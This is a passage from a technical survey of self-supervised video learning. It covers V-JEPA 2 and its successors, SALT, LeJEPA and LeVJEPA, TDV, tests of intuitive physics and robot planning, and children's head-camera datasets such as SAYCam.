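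The clearest comparison with supervised training is on predicting what a person will do next. Epic-Kitchens-100 contains 100 hours of cooking filmed from the cook's point of view, with 3,568 kinds of action. The task is to name an action from a clip that stops one second before it starts. Several actions are often plausible, so the score, recall-at-5, measures how often the right one is among five guesses, averaged over the kinds of action so that rare ones count as much as common ones. V-JEPA 2's predictor first produces a representation of the frame one second ahead, and a probe trained on labels turns this and the encoder's output into guesses. V-JEPA 2 scored 39.7. A supervised system built specifically for the task, with an explicit model of how hands meet objects, scored 25.8, and the best earlier system, which used a language model with 8 billion weights, scored 27.6. V-JEPA 2's accuracy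 fell for predictions further ahead.

V-JEPA 2 also did well as the visual part of a system that answers questions about video. Assran and colleagues connected four frozen encoders, one at a time, to the same language model and trained each combination on the same 18 million captioned images and videos. V-JEPA 2 averaged 52.3 over seven benchmarks, against 49.1 for the Perception Encoder, 48.1 for SigLIP 2 and 45.7 for DINOv2. Encoders trained on captions have usually worked better in systems that answer questions about photographs. The full system still learned much from text, through the language model and the captions, but the V-JEPA 2 encoder was trained without it.

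### V-JEPA 2.1: a loss on the visible patches

V-JEPA 2 was weak on dense tasks such as segmentation. With a linear probe, the billion-weight model scored 24.4 on ADE20k, against 49.5 for DINOv2. *V-JEPA 2.1* (Mur-Labadia, Muckley and colleagues, 2026) attributes this weakness to the loss, which covers only hidden patches. The encoder is therefore not trained to make a visible patch's representation describe that patch, and can use it to store information about the whole clip instead.

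Their remedy has the predictor output a representation for every visible patch too, and penalises the difference from the teacher's. The penalty for each visible patch has the weight

λᵢ = λ / √dᵢ

where dᵢ is the distance, in patches, to the nearest hidden one. With λ at 0.5, a visible patch next to a hidden one counts 0.5, and one four patches away counts 0.25. They also applied both losses to the outputs of three intermediate layers as well as the last. Intermediate layers then get an error signal from close by, but backpropagation still runs from the top of the network to the bottom.

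The table shows what each change did to an encoder with 300 million weights.

| | ImageNet | Something-Something v2 | ADE20k segmentation | Depth error (NYUv2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2 objective | 82.2% | 72.8% | 22.2 | 0.682 |
| With loss on visible patches | 72.6% | 62.5% | 33.8 | 0.474 |
| With loss on intermediate layers as well | 80.8% | 72.1% | 38.6 | 0.463 |

The first change improved results on the dense tasks but lowered accuracy by about ten points on each classification task. Mur-Labadia and colleagues suggest that the network can easily reduce the new loss by copying the visible patches' features to its output. The second change recovered most of the lost accuracy, though the reason is less clear.

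The final model has 2 billion weights and trained on 142 million photographs that DINOv2's team chose, instead of ImageNet. Its depth error of 0.307 is about the same as the 0.309 of DINOv3, a model more than three times its size. It still scores lower than DINOv3 on segmentation, with 47.9 against 55.9 on ADE20k and 85.0 against 86.6 on Pascal VOC.

The gains on video tasks are smaller than they look. The score for anticipation on Epic-Kitchens rose from 39.7 to 40.8, but the new model's one-billion-weight version scored only 38.4, so the improvement came from size. The Something-Something score rose from 77.3% to 77.7%, but the model had twice as many weights, and clips from that collection made up 17% of the video draws, up from about 7%. DINOv3, which trained only on still images, reaches 70.1% on the same benchmark when a probe combines its outputs across frames, 20 points above DINOv2.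 This suggests that a good part of what the benchmark measures doesn't require learning from motion.

### Targets from a frozen pixel model

V-JEPA 2 is far ahead of VideoMAEv2, which seems to support latent targets over pixel ones, but the two systems also differ in training data, masking and much else. Li, Huang and colleagues at Apple ran a cleaner test in *Rethinking JEPA* (2025). Their method, SALT, first trains a video encoder to reconstruct the pixels of hidden patches, using V-JEPA's masking, and then freezes it. A new network, the student, then learns to predict the frozen encoder's representations of hidden patches with V-JEPA's loss.

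Because the targets never change, the student can't collapse them to a constant, and the slowly updated teacher is unnecessary. The table compares probe accuracy on Something-Something v2 at the lower resolution.

| Weights | V-JEPA 2, 22 million samples | V-JEPA 2, 3.6 million videos | SALT, 3.6 million videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 million | 73.7% | 68.2% | 74.9% |
| 600 million | 74.0% | 73.4% | 75.4% |
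| 1 billion | 75.3% | not reported | 76.2% |

SALT outperformed V-JEPA 2 at every model size with about a sixth of the data. At a billion weights, it used roughly a third of the computation, including the teacher's training. It didn't exceed the 77.3% that V-JEPA 2 reached at high resolution, and doubling the weights to 2 billion brought no further gain, which Li and colleagues attribute to the limited data.

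The teacher didn't have to be good to train a good student. The best student with 2 billion weights learned from a teacher with 300 million. When Li and colleagues divided 240,000 training steps between teacher and student, the best result came from giving the teacher only 40,000. Students did better than any teacher of their own size or smaller. Li and colleagues don't claim to know why, or what makes a teacher useful.

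These results partly support latent targets, since students trained to predict representations outperformed their pixel-trained teachers. But those representations came from pixel reconstruction, the objective that supposedly makes a network waste effort on unpredictable details such as blades of grass, and they worked at least as well as targets that the network develops for itself. A pixel-trained encoder may already discard enough unpredictable detail to provide good targets. The second stage might also refine the encoder in a way that would help with many kinds of target.

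SALT can reduce the need for labels when comparing versions of a model. V-JEPA's targets move during training, so its loss is a poor guide to the quality of its representations, and engineers tend to compare versions with labelled probes or indirect measures. SALT keeps the teacher fixed, and the student's loss predicted its later probe accuracy almost perfectly (an R² of 0.951). A team could therefore pick a student's best checkpoint without labels. This doesn't work for picking a teacher, since neither the teacher's loss nor the variety in its representations predicted how well its students would do.

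### Surprise at impossible events

Psychologists test what infants know about objects by showing them possible and impossible events and measuring how long they look at each. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, adapted this method to the first V-JEPA. They gave the model the start of a video, had its predictor forecast the representations of the following frames, and measured the distance between the forecast and the encoder's representations of the actual frames. They call this distance surprise. Each test pairs a possible video with an impossible one, such as a ball rolling behind a screen and never coming out, and checks whether the impossible video produces more surprise. Guessing scores 50%.

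V-JEPA scored 98% on IntPhys, a set of simple computer-generated scenes, and 66% and 62% on two other benchmarks, GRASP and InfLevel-lab. VideoMAEv2 scored little better than networks with random weights, and so did two language models that accept video, Qwen2-VL and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The language models took a different test, in which they had to say which video was impossible, and AI companies have since replaced both. The scores are best cases because, for every system, Garrido and colleagues chose the length of past video that gave the highest score on each physical property.

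The results vary by property. A smaller V-JEPA was much better than untrained networks at detecting when an object had vanished or changed shape. On GRASP, it scored 98% on whether an object has support beneath it, compared with 58% for untrained networks. It was not significantly better than them on collisions, colour changes, or whether solid objects pass through each other. Garrido and colleagues suspect that the low frame rate hides fast interactions.

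They found above-chance performance even with 128 hours of training video, and read the results as evidence against the view that a mind needs built-in knowledge of objects. They also argue that learning the representation jointly with the prediction is sufficient for understanding intuitive physics. That may be true, but SALT shows that joint learning isn't necessary, because Li and colleagues ran the same tests and found intuitive physics in their student models too.

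Within months, video models scored at or close to chance on a harder test, IntPhys 2, on which people are nearly perfect. It is one of three benchmarks that accompanied Meta's *Introducing the V-JEPA 2 world model and new benchmarks for physical reasoning* (2025). Like the first IntPhys, it uses pairs of computer-generated videos that are identical until something impossible happens in one of them. Since the two tests work the same way, the 98% score on the first IntPhys probably depended heavily on its simple scenes. A network that had learned a general rule, such as that objects persist, should have kept more of its advantage.

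### Four video encoders under stress

The best evidence that latent prediction has some distinctive benefit comes from tests on degraded video. *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling* (Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues, 2026) compared V-JEPA 2 and 2.1 with VideoMAEv2 and Google's VideoPrism, which learns partly from video captions. All four models had about 300 million weights and used the same type of probe.

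One experiment damaged Something-Something clips with noise, snow, blur and missing blocks. With the most severe missing blocks, V-JEPA 2.1 correctly identified 46.1% of the actions, while VideoPrism fell to 2.7%. Yet VideoPrism's representations had a cosine similarity above 0.98 to those of the undamaged clips. A representation can therefore be very stable and still lose the small differences that separate one action from another.

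Another test played the clips backwards. The probes on V-JEPA's encoders then tended to switch to the opposite action, such as from pushing something left to right to pulling it right to left. The V-JEPA models scored 2.4 times as high as VideoMAEv2 and 9 times as high as VideoPrism on a measure that combines this tendency with how far reversal moves the representation. Alrasheed and colleagues attribute this to V-JEPA learning to predict the future from the past. That explanation fits V-JEPA 2 poorly, because its encoder also receives the later frames, but filling a gap in a moving scene may still require some information about the direction of motion.

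Finally, they used each frozen encoder to plan the movements of a simulated robot arm. With damaged images, planning succeeded in 83 of 180 attempts with V-JEPA 2.1, 12 with VideoPrism and 1 with VideoMAEv2.

The comparison with VideoPrism looks unfair. It correctly labelled only 29.9% of the undamaged Something-Something clips here, but its billion-weight version has scored 68.5% elsewhere, so the smaller size or the set-up must have put it at a disadvantage. V-JEPA had also been trained on Something-Something. But the four encoders ranked in the same order on a second dataset of kitchen activities, and the first V-JEPA, trained on far less video than V-JEPA 2, did just as well on Something-Something (70.3% against 70.1%). Alrasheed and colleagues describe the results as consistent with the training objective making a difference, and say that isolating its effect would require retraining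 every model on the same data.

### Planning for a robot arm

Filling gaps in video doesn't teach a model the consequences of its own actions. To add this, Assran and colleagues froze V-JEPA 2's encoder and trained a new predictor with 300 million weights on under 62 hours of video of a robot arm. People had operated the arm by remote control, and each frame came with a record of the gripper's position, its angle and how far it was open. The team call the video unlabelled because they used no information about which task the operator was attempting or whether the attempt succeeded.

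This predictor forecasts the representation of the next frame from the representations of the frames so far, the arm's state and the next movement. The loss is the absolute difference between the predicted and actual representations. To make errors build up less quickly, a second loss term applies the same comparison one step later, after the predictor has taken its own prediction as input.

To use it, a person gives the system a photograph of the desired result. The program encodes the photograph and the current camera image, and scores each candidate movement by

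energy(a) = ‖ P(a; s, z) − z_g ‖₁

Here a is the movement, s the arm's state, z the representation of the current image and z_g that of the goal photograph. Suppose z_g is (0.9, 0.2). If the predictor outputs (0.8, 0.3) for a move to the right and (0.1, 0.2) for a move to the left, the energies are 0.2 and 0.8, so the program chooses the move to the right. In practice it draws 800 random movements, keeps the ones with the lowest energy, draws new ones around them and repeats this ten times. It carries out the best movement, takes a new picture and plans again, at about 16 seconds per movement.

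The team tried this on robot arms in two laboratories that hadn't contributed any training data. The table gives success rates over 20 attempts per task. Octo, the comparison system, was trained on more than a million robot recordings to imitate the operators' movements.

| Task | V-JEPA 2 planner | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
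| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65% | 10% |

A planner built on Cosmos, a video generator, succeeded at reaching in 80% of attempts but never completed a pick-and-place. Generating video is slow, so the planner took four minutes to choose each movement even though it considered only a tenth as many candidates as V-JEPA 2's planner. This smaller search may explain part of its weaker performance. With V-JEPA 2.1's encoder, the success rate for grasping a cup rose from 60% to 70%, and to 80% when the program planned eight movements ahead. Each figure comes from ten attempts, so the total improvement is two more successful grasps.

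The pick-and-place tasks required more human help than grasping. People supplied two intermediate photographs, one of the object in the gripper and one of it near its destination, and the program switched from one to the next on a fixed schedule. The team also moved the camera by hand until they found a position that worked, because the predictor has to infer from the picture which direction is left for the arm.

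### Who supplies the goal

Without the goal photograph, the formula has no z_g to compare a future with. The predictor can still predict the results of dropping the cup and of setting it down, but nothing in its predictions marks one result as better. Training does not teach this either, because the 62 hours included failed attempts as well as successful ones, and correctly predicting a failure lowers the loss just as much as correctly predicting a success. A label in supervised training provides an error signal and also specifies what somebody wants from the network, and predicting the data replaces only the error signal.

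LeCun would accept most of this. In his 2022 paper, a separate, built-in cost module scores outcomes, and the system uses the predictor to find actions that lead to a low cost. On this view the objection is correct but doesn't count against the proposal, which never relied on prediction to supply goals. What matters is how much less people have to supply once the system has learned how the world behaves. For the robot, they supply one to three photographs per task, and no rewards or demonstrations of that task. Learning from failed attempts is then a strength, since a system that copies operators has to leave out recordings of failures.

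Photographs are an awkward way to state a goal, however, because the energy measures the distance to the whole picture, including irrelevant details such as an object that has since moved. Someone also has to produce a picture of a result that doesn't exist yet. Assran and colleagues hope to accept instructions in words instead, which would be more convenient. But the link between the words and the representations would have to come from text written by people, so the human contribution would shift to that text.

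The system could generate some of the goals itself. Assran and colleagues want to train models that predict at several time scales, so that a slow, coarse predictor could select the intermediate states that people now supply as photographs. This seems a reasonable hope for intermediate goals, because they depend on how the world works. A cup has to be in the gripper before it can be on the shelf. The same reasoning doesn't apply to the final goal, since how the world works doesn't determine whether the cup should be on the shelf.

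Engineers could also reward a system for reaching states it predicts badly, which would give it a goal derived from prediction alone. This kind of curiosity can make an agent explore and collect useful data. But a screen of random static never becomes predictable, so an agent with no other goal may have no reason to stop watching it.

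## TDV and LeVJEPA: which hand-built assumptions video training can drop

DINOv3 and V-JEPA 2 learned without labels, but people still decided how to crop and recolour the images, which patches to hide and how slowly the teacher should follow the student. Each choice carries an assumption, for example that two crops of a photograph show the same thing. Two systems from 2026 test how many of these choices video makes unnecessary. Temporal Difference in Vision (TDV), released in June, drops random cropping, recolouring and masking and learns from the change between consecutive frames. LeVJEPA, released in August, drops the teacher and the predictor but keeps cropping and recolouring.

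### The next frame as the current frame plus a change

Daithankar, Gladstone and colleagues (2026), in *You Don't Need Strong Assumptions*, trained two networks together. A frame encoder turns each frame into a representation. A motion encoder receives the pixel-by-pixel difference between two frames a quarter of a second apart and outputs a correction to the earlier frame's representation. After the correction, the representation should equal that of the later frame:

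ẑₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ) + m(xₜ₊₁ − xₜ ; f(xₜ))

Here xₜ is the current frame, f the frame encoder and m the motion encoder, which also receives the current frame's representation because the same change in pixels can mean different things in different scenes. The loss is

loss = 1.5 ‖ẑₜ₊₁ − sg(f̄(xₜ₊₁))‖² + 1.5 × DINO loss

where f̄ is the frame encoder's teacher and sg is the stop-gradient, as in V-JEPA 2. The DINO loss compares the prototype probabilities of the predicted and actual next frames. Backpropagation carries both errors through both networks.

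Daithankar and colleagues present this as learning from one weak assumption, that the past causes the future. But TDV's motion encoder receives the change that actually happened, and accounting for a change is easier than forecasting it. In the light sensor example from the first section, the network had to learn the ratio between two readings to forecast 0.4 from 1. In TDV, the motion encoder would receive their difference, −0.6. If the frame encoder multiplies each reading by 0.5, the two representations are 0.5 and 0.2, and the motion encoder only has to multiply −0.6 by the same 0.5 to get the correction of −0.3. This works for any weight and any pair of readings, so a network this simple can satisfy the equation without learning how brightness changes. Real encoders aren't simple multiplications, so TDV's motion encoder does have to learn how a change in pixels alters the representation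 of a particular scene.

Supplying the difference removes the averaging problem. If a ball may roll left or right, the difference image shows which way it went, so the network doesn't have to average the two outcomes. For the same reason, training doesn't push the network to learn where balls tend to go. The equation also works for a video played backwards, with the sign of every pixel difference reversed, so it doesn't depend on causes coming before effects.

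### What time can replace

Daithankar and colleagues removed the hand-made changes from DINO, a standard recipe, one after another to measure how much it depends on them. The table shows ImageNet accuracy with a nearest-neighbour probe.

| Recipe | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| DINO with all augmentations | 24.63% |
| Without recolouring, blurring and similar changes | 16.44% |
| Also without the small crops | 13.64% |
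| Also without random cropping of one of the two large views | 8.04% |
| Without any random cropping | 0.84% (collapse) |
| TDV | 8.79% |

TDV uses none of these changes and trains without collapsing. It relies on the passage of time instead, and is about as accurate as a DINO model that still randomly crops one view, with roughly a third of the full recipe's accuracy.

Training collapsed when TDV dropped its motion encoder and used two consecutive frames as the two views for DINO. It also collapsed without the squared-error term, and when the motion encoder received a whole frame instead of the difference between frames. Without centring, which subtracts a running average from the teacher's scores, the correct category was among the top five guesses 11.15% of the time, down from 17.05%. TDV therefore still depends on the teacher and on some of DINO's other safeguards.

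People also chose the quarter-second gap between frames. According to Daithankar and colleagues, a much shorter gap leaves almost no difference to learn from in slow scenes, while a much longer one makes objects jump too far for the difference to show coherent motion. They compared versions of the recipe by ImageNet score, so labels influenced the design here too.

### The claim to match DINO on dense tasks

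Daithankar and colleagues say that TDV "matches state-of-the-art recipes on dense spatial tasks". Those recipes are DINO and iBOT, both from 2021, which they retrained on Something-Something v2. The table gives results for the small version of each model. Cityscapes is a segmentation benchmark of street scenes. Optical flow is the movement of each pixel between two frames, and the stereo task estimates depth from a pair of cameras.

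| | DINO | iBOT | TDV |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADE20K segmentation | 10.71 | 10.60 | 10.54 |
| Cityscapes segmentation | 39.85 | 39.34 | 37.54 |
| Optical flow, average error in pixels | 13.03 | 11.31 | 9.84 |
| Stereo, pixels wrong by more than 1 | 45.30% | 44.91% | 39.70% |
| ImageNet, linear probe, top five | 44.19% | 41.29% | 17.52% |
| Something-Something v2 actions, linear probe, top five | 19.50% | 20.30% | 10.10% |

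The near-tie on ADE20K only weakly supports the claim, because all three models score very low and the benchmark barely separates them. On Cityscapes, TDV trails DINO by 2.3 points with the small model and by 3.8 with the larger one (36.21 against 39.97). TDV also used smaller image patches than the other models, 14 pixels wide instead of 16, which usually helps on tasks like these.

The results on optical flow and stereo are better, though TDV's average stereo error was larger than its rivals'. On a harder version of the flow test, the larger TDV model made slightly bigger errors than DINO (11.85 against 11.28). For both tasks, the team retrained the whole network on labelled examples, so the scores reflect how good a starting point the encoder is more than what its frozen representations contain.

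TDV is much worse at classification, including classifying actions in the dataset it trained on. The team expected this, because an encoder that isn't trained to treat two crops of a dog as the same is under little pressure to discard the dog's position and lighting. The action probe used only the frame encoder's output on eight separate frames, so it missed whatever the motion encoder had learned.

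### Do weaker assumptions win as data grows?

TDV's low scores would matter less if it improved faster than its rivals with more data, and Daithankar and colleagues argue that it should. An assumption such as "two crops mean the same" is only approximately true. It usefully guides training when there is little data, but with a lot of data it stops the encoder from learning exceptions it could otherwise learn.

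To test this, they trained DINO with an added task of predicting hidden patches, using 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 100% of ImageNet. They used the share of hidden patches to measure the strength of the assumption, since hiding more of an image assumes that less of it is needed. With 0.1% of the images, accuracy was more than 12 points lower when 30% of the patches were hidden than when 50% were. With all of ImageNet, hiding 30% did better than hiding 50%. Hiding 10% also gained on hiding 50% as the data increased, but remained behind it.

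This is evidence that the best masking ratio falls as data grows. It is weaker evidence about assumptions in general, because every version kept random cropping, and removing that made DINO collapse. DINOv3 trained on more than a thousand times as many images and still uses both crops and masks, though its largest model may not have been tested without them.

More video didn't improve TDV itself. After 200,000 steps, a model trained on FineVideo, a collection with about twice as much video as Something-Something, reached 10.75% top-five accuracy, compared with 17.05% for one trained on Something-Something. It took about 600,000 steps to reach 16.04%. Combining several collections also gave worse results than using one. Daithankar and colleagues blame the quality of the available video and settings they had tuned on Something-Something. FineVideo is full of cuts between scenes, and another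 collection, filmed from people's heads, has jerky camera movement, so the difference between frames often reflects the editing or the camera and not the objects. That explanation is plausible, but it means that TDV depends on someone selecting short clips with clean, steady motion, which partly replaces the augmentations used before.

### A penalty instead of a teacher

LeVJEPA removes a different set of hand-built parts. Its method comes from *LeJEPA* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2025), which was designed to prevent collapse without a teacher, a stop-gradient or decoys. *LeJEPA* uses a penalty called SIGReg (sketched isotropic Gaussian regularization), which pushes the representations of a batch of images towards a bell-shaped cloud that is equally wide in every direction.

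It is hard to test the shape of a cloud in hundreds of dimensions directly, so SIGReg tests many one-dimensional shadows of it. At each training step, the program

1. draws about a thousand random directions;
2. multiplies each representation by a direction, number by number, and adds up the products, which gives one number per image;
3. measures how far this list of numbers is from a standard bell curve, with mean 0 and variance 1;
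4. averages the result over all the directions.

The Cramér–Wold theorem justifies the shortcut. It implies that if the cloud's projection onto every direction is a standard bell curve, the whole cloud must have the desired shape.

For the third step, SIGReg uses the Epps–Pulley test, which looks at averages of waves. For a standard bell curve, the average of cos(tx) is e^(−t²/2) for any frequency t, and the average of sin(tx) is 0. The penalty for one direction is

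∫ | average of e^(itx) − e^(−t²/2) |² e^(−t²/2) dt

where e^(itx) combines the cosine and the sine. The program approximates the integral at 17 frequencies.

Suppose a batch of four images has the values −1.2, −0.3, 0.3 and 1.2 along one direction, while a collapsed encoder gives 0 for all four. The table compares the average cosines.

| Frequency t | Bell curve | Spread-out batch | Collapsed batch |
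|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.607 | 0.659 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.135 | 0.044 | 1 |

At a frequency of 2, the squared gap is 0.008 for the spread-out batch and 0.748 for the collapsed one. Collapsing to a different constant doesn't help, because the average wave still has size 1 at every frequency, unlike the bell curve's. So a collapsed encoder still predicts perfectly, but it always incurs the SIGReg penalty.

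Balestriero and LeCun chose the bell shape because nobody knows in advance what an encoder will be used for. If representations are widely spread in one direction and squeezed in another, a linear probe does worse on a task that depends on the squeezed direction. They proved that equal spread in every direction gives the smallest error on the worst-case task.

Removing the teacher and predictor from earlier methods reduced accuracy to chance. Adding SIGReg prevented this, though a teacher still helped vision transformers a little. The highest ImageNet accuracy reported in these experiments, 79% with a linear probe, is close to the 79.3% of I-JEPA, a similar-sized encoder that uses a teacher.

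LeJEPA's training loss also tracks model quality better than the losses of most earlier methods. Across many training runs, the rank correlation between the loss and labelled accuracy was about 85%. It rose to nearly 99% when Balestriero and LeCun divided the loss by a power of SIGReg's weight, but they chose that power by comparing the loss with labelled accuracy, so the 99% figure depends partly on labels.

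### How much collapse SIGReg rules out

The guarantee holds for infinitely many directions and a very large batch. In *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, Das and Chaudhari (2026) tested ordinary batches of 256 representations with 64 numbers each. They confined the representations to a 32-dimensional slice of the space, so half the dimensions carried no information, then adjusted them within that slice to make the SIGReg penalty as small as possible. The test accepted 90% of these batches as bell-shaped, and it accepted all of them when the slice had 48 dimensions.

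Adding directions doesn't solve this, because the limit comes from sampling noise. With 48 of 64 dimensions in use, the typical squared difference in the shadows' variance between directions is about 0.010. Chance alone produces about 0.008 in a batch of 256, which makes the real difference hard to detect. In a batch of 1,024, chance produces only about 0.002, and SIGReg rejects the batches. Das and Chaudhari constructed these examples to defeat the test, but they also measured LeJEPA encoders during training and found that the representations effectively used far fewer dimensions than were available.

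They also found that LeJEPA's two goals conflict. Suppose the representations of two views of an ambiguous photograph point 60 degrees apart. The squared distance between them is 4 if both have length 2, and 1 if both have length 1. Training can therefore reduce the prediction loss by shortening the representations of ambiguous images, but the other goal is to match a target cloud in which length doesn't depend on direction. Their penalty, PolarReg, controls lengths and directions separately and lets them depend on each other. With it, a vision transformer of about 300 million weights reached 77.2% accuracy on ImageNet after 100 passes through the data, compared with 75.6% without it.

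PolarReg still doesn't beat the older methods. After 400 passes, a medium-sized PolarReg encoder scored 76.7%, compared with 78.2% for the 2021 DINO and 79.8% for iBOT. So on photographs, researchers can now drop the teacher without collapse, but they lose some accuracy.

### LeVJEPA: crops of the same moment

Kuhn, Maes and colleagues (2026), in *LeVJEPA*, applied this recipe to video. From each clip of 16 frames, the program makes one full-sized view and several smaller views, which it crops and recolours. All the views cover the same 16 frames. One encoder processes them all, and the loss is

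loss = (1 / (V + 1)) Σᵥ ‖z₀ − zᵥ‖² + 0.02 × SIGReg

where z₀ is the representation of the full view, zᵥ that of a smaller one and V the number of smaller views. There is no teacher and no stop-gradient, so the gradient flows through both sides of each comparison.

LeVJEPA's views differ in crop and colour, as SimCLR's did, and its error comes from the same assumption that such changes don't matter. Despite its name, it doesn't predict one moment from another. The encoder does process frames in order, and each frame's patches receive information only from that frame and earlier ones. Kuhn and colleagues found that this restriction didn't reduce accuracy (51.2% on ImageNet with it and 50.7% without). The restriction limits what information the encoder can use for each frame but doesn't change the target.

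The savings come mostly from discarding 95% of the patches in every view at random, which leaves about 157 of 3,136 patches in the full view and 29 of 576 in a smaller one. Discarding patches in effect serves as another augmentation, and ImageNet accuracy rose from 33.9% with all the patches to 47.6% with 5% of them. On Something-Something, which tests motion recognition, accuracy fell once the program discarded more than 30% of the patches, although longer training recovered most of the drop.

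Kuhn and colleagues trained LeVJEPA and V-JEPA 2 on the same fifth of a collection of human-action videos, for the same number of passes. LeVJEPA's accuracy was similar or better, with 5.6 to 20.8 times less computation. The medium-sized LeVJEPA model needed 4.8 billion billion operations, compared with 36.4 billion billion for V-JEPA 2, and came within a point of V-JEPA 2's accuracy on ImageNet.

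Every method then got the same amount of computation, which let LeVJEPA train for 1,085 passes. Its number of small views also rose from four to ten.

| | ImageNet | Something-Something v2 | Kinetics-400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeVJEPA | 61.0% | 40.4% | 44.6% |
| VideoMAEv2 | 53.4% | 43.6% | 37.4% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 51.6% | 42.5% | 40.7% |

LeVJEPA leads by 7.6 points on ImageNet, where appearance is enough, and trails by 3.2 points on Something-Something, where motion matters most. One would expect this from training on crops and colours. The two methods that fill in missing parts of the video did better on motion, despite far fewer passes through the data.

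To test whether clips teach a model more than still images, Kuhn and colleagues trained DINOv2 on single frames from the same videos, using as much computation as LeVJEPA's shorter run. DINOv2 scored 53.8% on ImageNet and LeVJEPA 50.7%, but on Something-Something DINOv2 scored 16.9% and LeVJEPA 30.4%. Training on clips therefore provides a lot of information about motion and makes object recognition only slightly worse, even though the training target isn't temporal. It probably helps that the views of a clip cover the same time window, because the clip's movement is then one of the things they have in common.

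All these models are small. A larger one that the team trained on more varied video reached 69.5% on ImageNet and 55.0% on Something-Something. V-JEPA 2's encoder of about the same size scored 73.7% on Something-Something, with much more data and computation. Nobody has yet shown that LeVJEPA's savings hold at that scale. The savings do make small experiments practical. A tiny model trained for 12 hours on one consumer graphics card, using eight videos filmed by people walking, went from 8.9% to 25.2% on ImageNet.

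### When the background crowds out the ball

A representation can be well spread out and still omit everything that moves. Sobal and colleagues (2022), in *Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features*, gave a short proof of this for systems that predict the next frame's representation. Suppose each clip has a background of random noise that stays the same from frame to frame but differs between clips. If an encoder copies only the noise, prediction is trivial because the next representation is identical to the current one. The representations still vary between clips, so penalties against collapse don't prevent this solution. The proof covers contrastive losses and VICReg, an older penalty that requires enough variance in each number of the representation and no correlation between numbers. The same solution can satisfy SIGReg exactly if the noise follows a bell curve.

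They tested this with a million short clips of a single moving dot. When the background changed in every frame, the latent predictors learned the dot's position at least as well as a system that reconstructed pixels. When the background stayed fixed within each clip, the latent predictors failed to learn the position, while the pixel system still learned it unless the background noise was much brighter than the dot. The argument for latent targets is that they leave out what is hard to predict. This helps when it removes flickering grass, but it hurts when the drifting clouds in a dash-cam video are easier to predict than the other cars.

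Karmann, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MotionJEPA*, found the same failure with SIGReg. They trained LeWorldModel, a system that uses SIGReg to learn how a scene responds to actions, on a version of Pong. They then used probes to read each object's position, where an error of 1 is no better than always guessing the average. The error was 0.003 for the scoreboard, which rarely changes, and 0.999 for the ball. An untrained network had an error of only 0.143 for the ball, so training had removed information about its position. Retuning the settings for this game reduced the ball's error to 0.163, but retuning did not fix the problem for moving obstacles in a harder game.

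This did not show up in the training loss. In another game, in which a dinosaur jumps over cactuses, the error for the dinosaur fell to about 0.1 early in training and then rose back to 1, and the rise did not show up in the loss either. A team that chose between versions by training loss, as Balestriero and LeCun suggest for still images, could pick one that no longer represented the dinosaur.

Karmann and colleagues' remedy uses the difference between two frames as a target, whereas TDV uses it as an input. One network encodes the difference image, and another predicts that encoding from the representations of the two frames. SIGReg keeps the encoding from becoming constant, so the frame representations have to contain whatever changed. TDV's equation doesn't require this, since a representation that keeps only the fixed background satisfies it with a correction of zero. With the new target,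 the ball's error in Pong fell to 0.005. In four simulated control tasks with a fixed wood-grain background, planning succeeded 81.8% of the time on average, compared with 20.4% for LeWorldModel.

Encoders don't always favour slow features, because a feature that is itself unpredictable can still help to predict others (Levy, 2026, *Predictive Closure*). Nobody can tell from a video frame when a traffic light will change, but its colour helps to predict whether the cars will stop. Levy's controlled experiments showed that such features can become better represented when they help to predict others. What an encoder keeps therefore depends on how the things in a scene affect one another. An isolated ball in front of a static scoreboard is close to the worst case for keeping the ball, because the ball doesn't affect anything else in the scene.

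Training a video model to capture motion can also make it worse at capturing appearance. Adhikari (2026), in *Factorized Latent Dynamics for Video JEPA*, tried 18 additions to a small V-JEPA, running each once. In the larger set of experiments, 10 of 14 additions lowered accuracy on a 100-category version of ImageNet by more than five points. Training the encoder to predict how its representation would change raised accuracy on Something-Something from 8.4% to 13.4%, but lowered it on the image test from 24.9% to 22.8%. The most balanced version reserved half of each representation for appearance and half for change, and gave extra weight to the patches that were hardest to predict. It gained 5.9 points on the image test and 3.2 on Something-Something, and lost 0.3 on a test of diving moves. Adhikari set the even split between appearance and change by hand rather than learning it from data.

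## Training on a child's head-camera recordings

V-JEPA 2 was trained on video filtered by resemblance to benchmark clips, and TDV needed short clips with steady motion. An infant, by contrast, learns from whatever is in front of it, including long stretches of the same kitchen. Researchers have tried to reproduce this by fixing cameras to children's heads and training networks on the recordings.

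### What the cameras recorded

Sullivan, Mei and colleagues (2021) published *SAYCam*, a set of recordings of three children, known as S, A and Y, who wore a camera for about two hours a week between the ages of 6 and 32 months. Most of the experiments below use 194 hours from S, 141 from A and 137 from Y. The footage covers meals, play, reading and trips outdoors. All three families spoke English, and *On the Robustness of Modeling Grounded Word Learning* notes that each child's main caregiver was a psychologist.

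SAYCam's video quality is poor. In *The BabyView dataset*, Long, Sparks and colleagues (2024) list its low resolution, blur, timestamps printed on the frames, and a narrow vertical view that often cuts off the child's hands. Their collection, BabyView, has 868 hours of video from 31 families, mostly in the United States, with children from 5 months to 3 years old. It uses a better camera, mounted on a safety helmet, with sensors that record head movement.

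The recordings aren't a random sample of a childhood, though nobody chose the scenes for their content. Parents decided when to put the camera on, and BabyView's families had six months afterwards to withdraw any footage. Some researchers then narrow the footage further. *BabyVLM-V2* (2025) trains only on the clips that contain speech, which leaves 138 of SAYCam's 478 hours.

### Guessing the episode

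Orhan, Gupta and Lake (2020), in *Self-supervised learning through the eyes of a child*, used a method they call temporal classification. They cut each child's recordings into episodes of equal length and trained a network to tell which episode a single frame came from. Episodes of 288 seconds worked best, which divides the 221 hours of recordings from child S into about 2,760 episodes. The network is trained with an ordinary classification loss, with the episode's number in place of a human label. An encoder that gives every frame the same representation has a loss of at least log 2,760, or about 7.9, so the loss discourages collapse.

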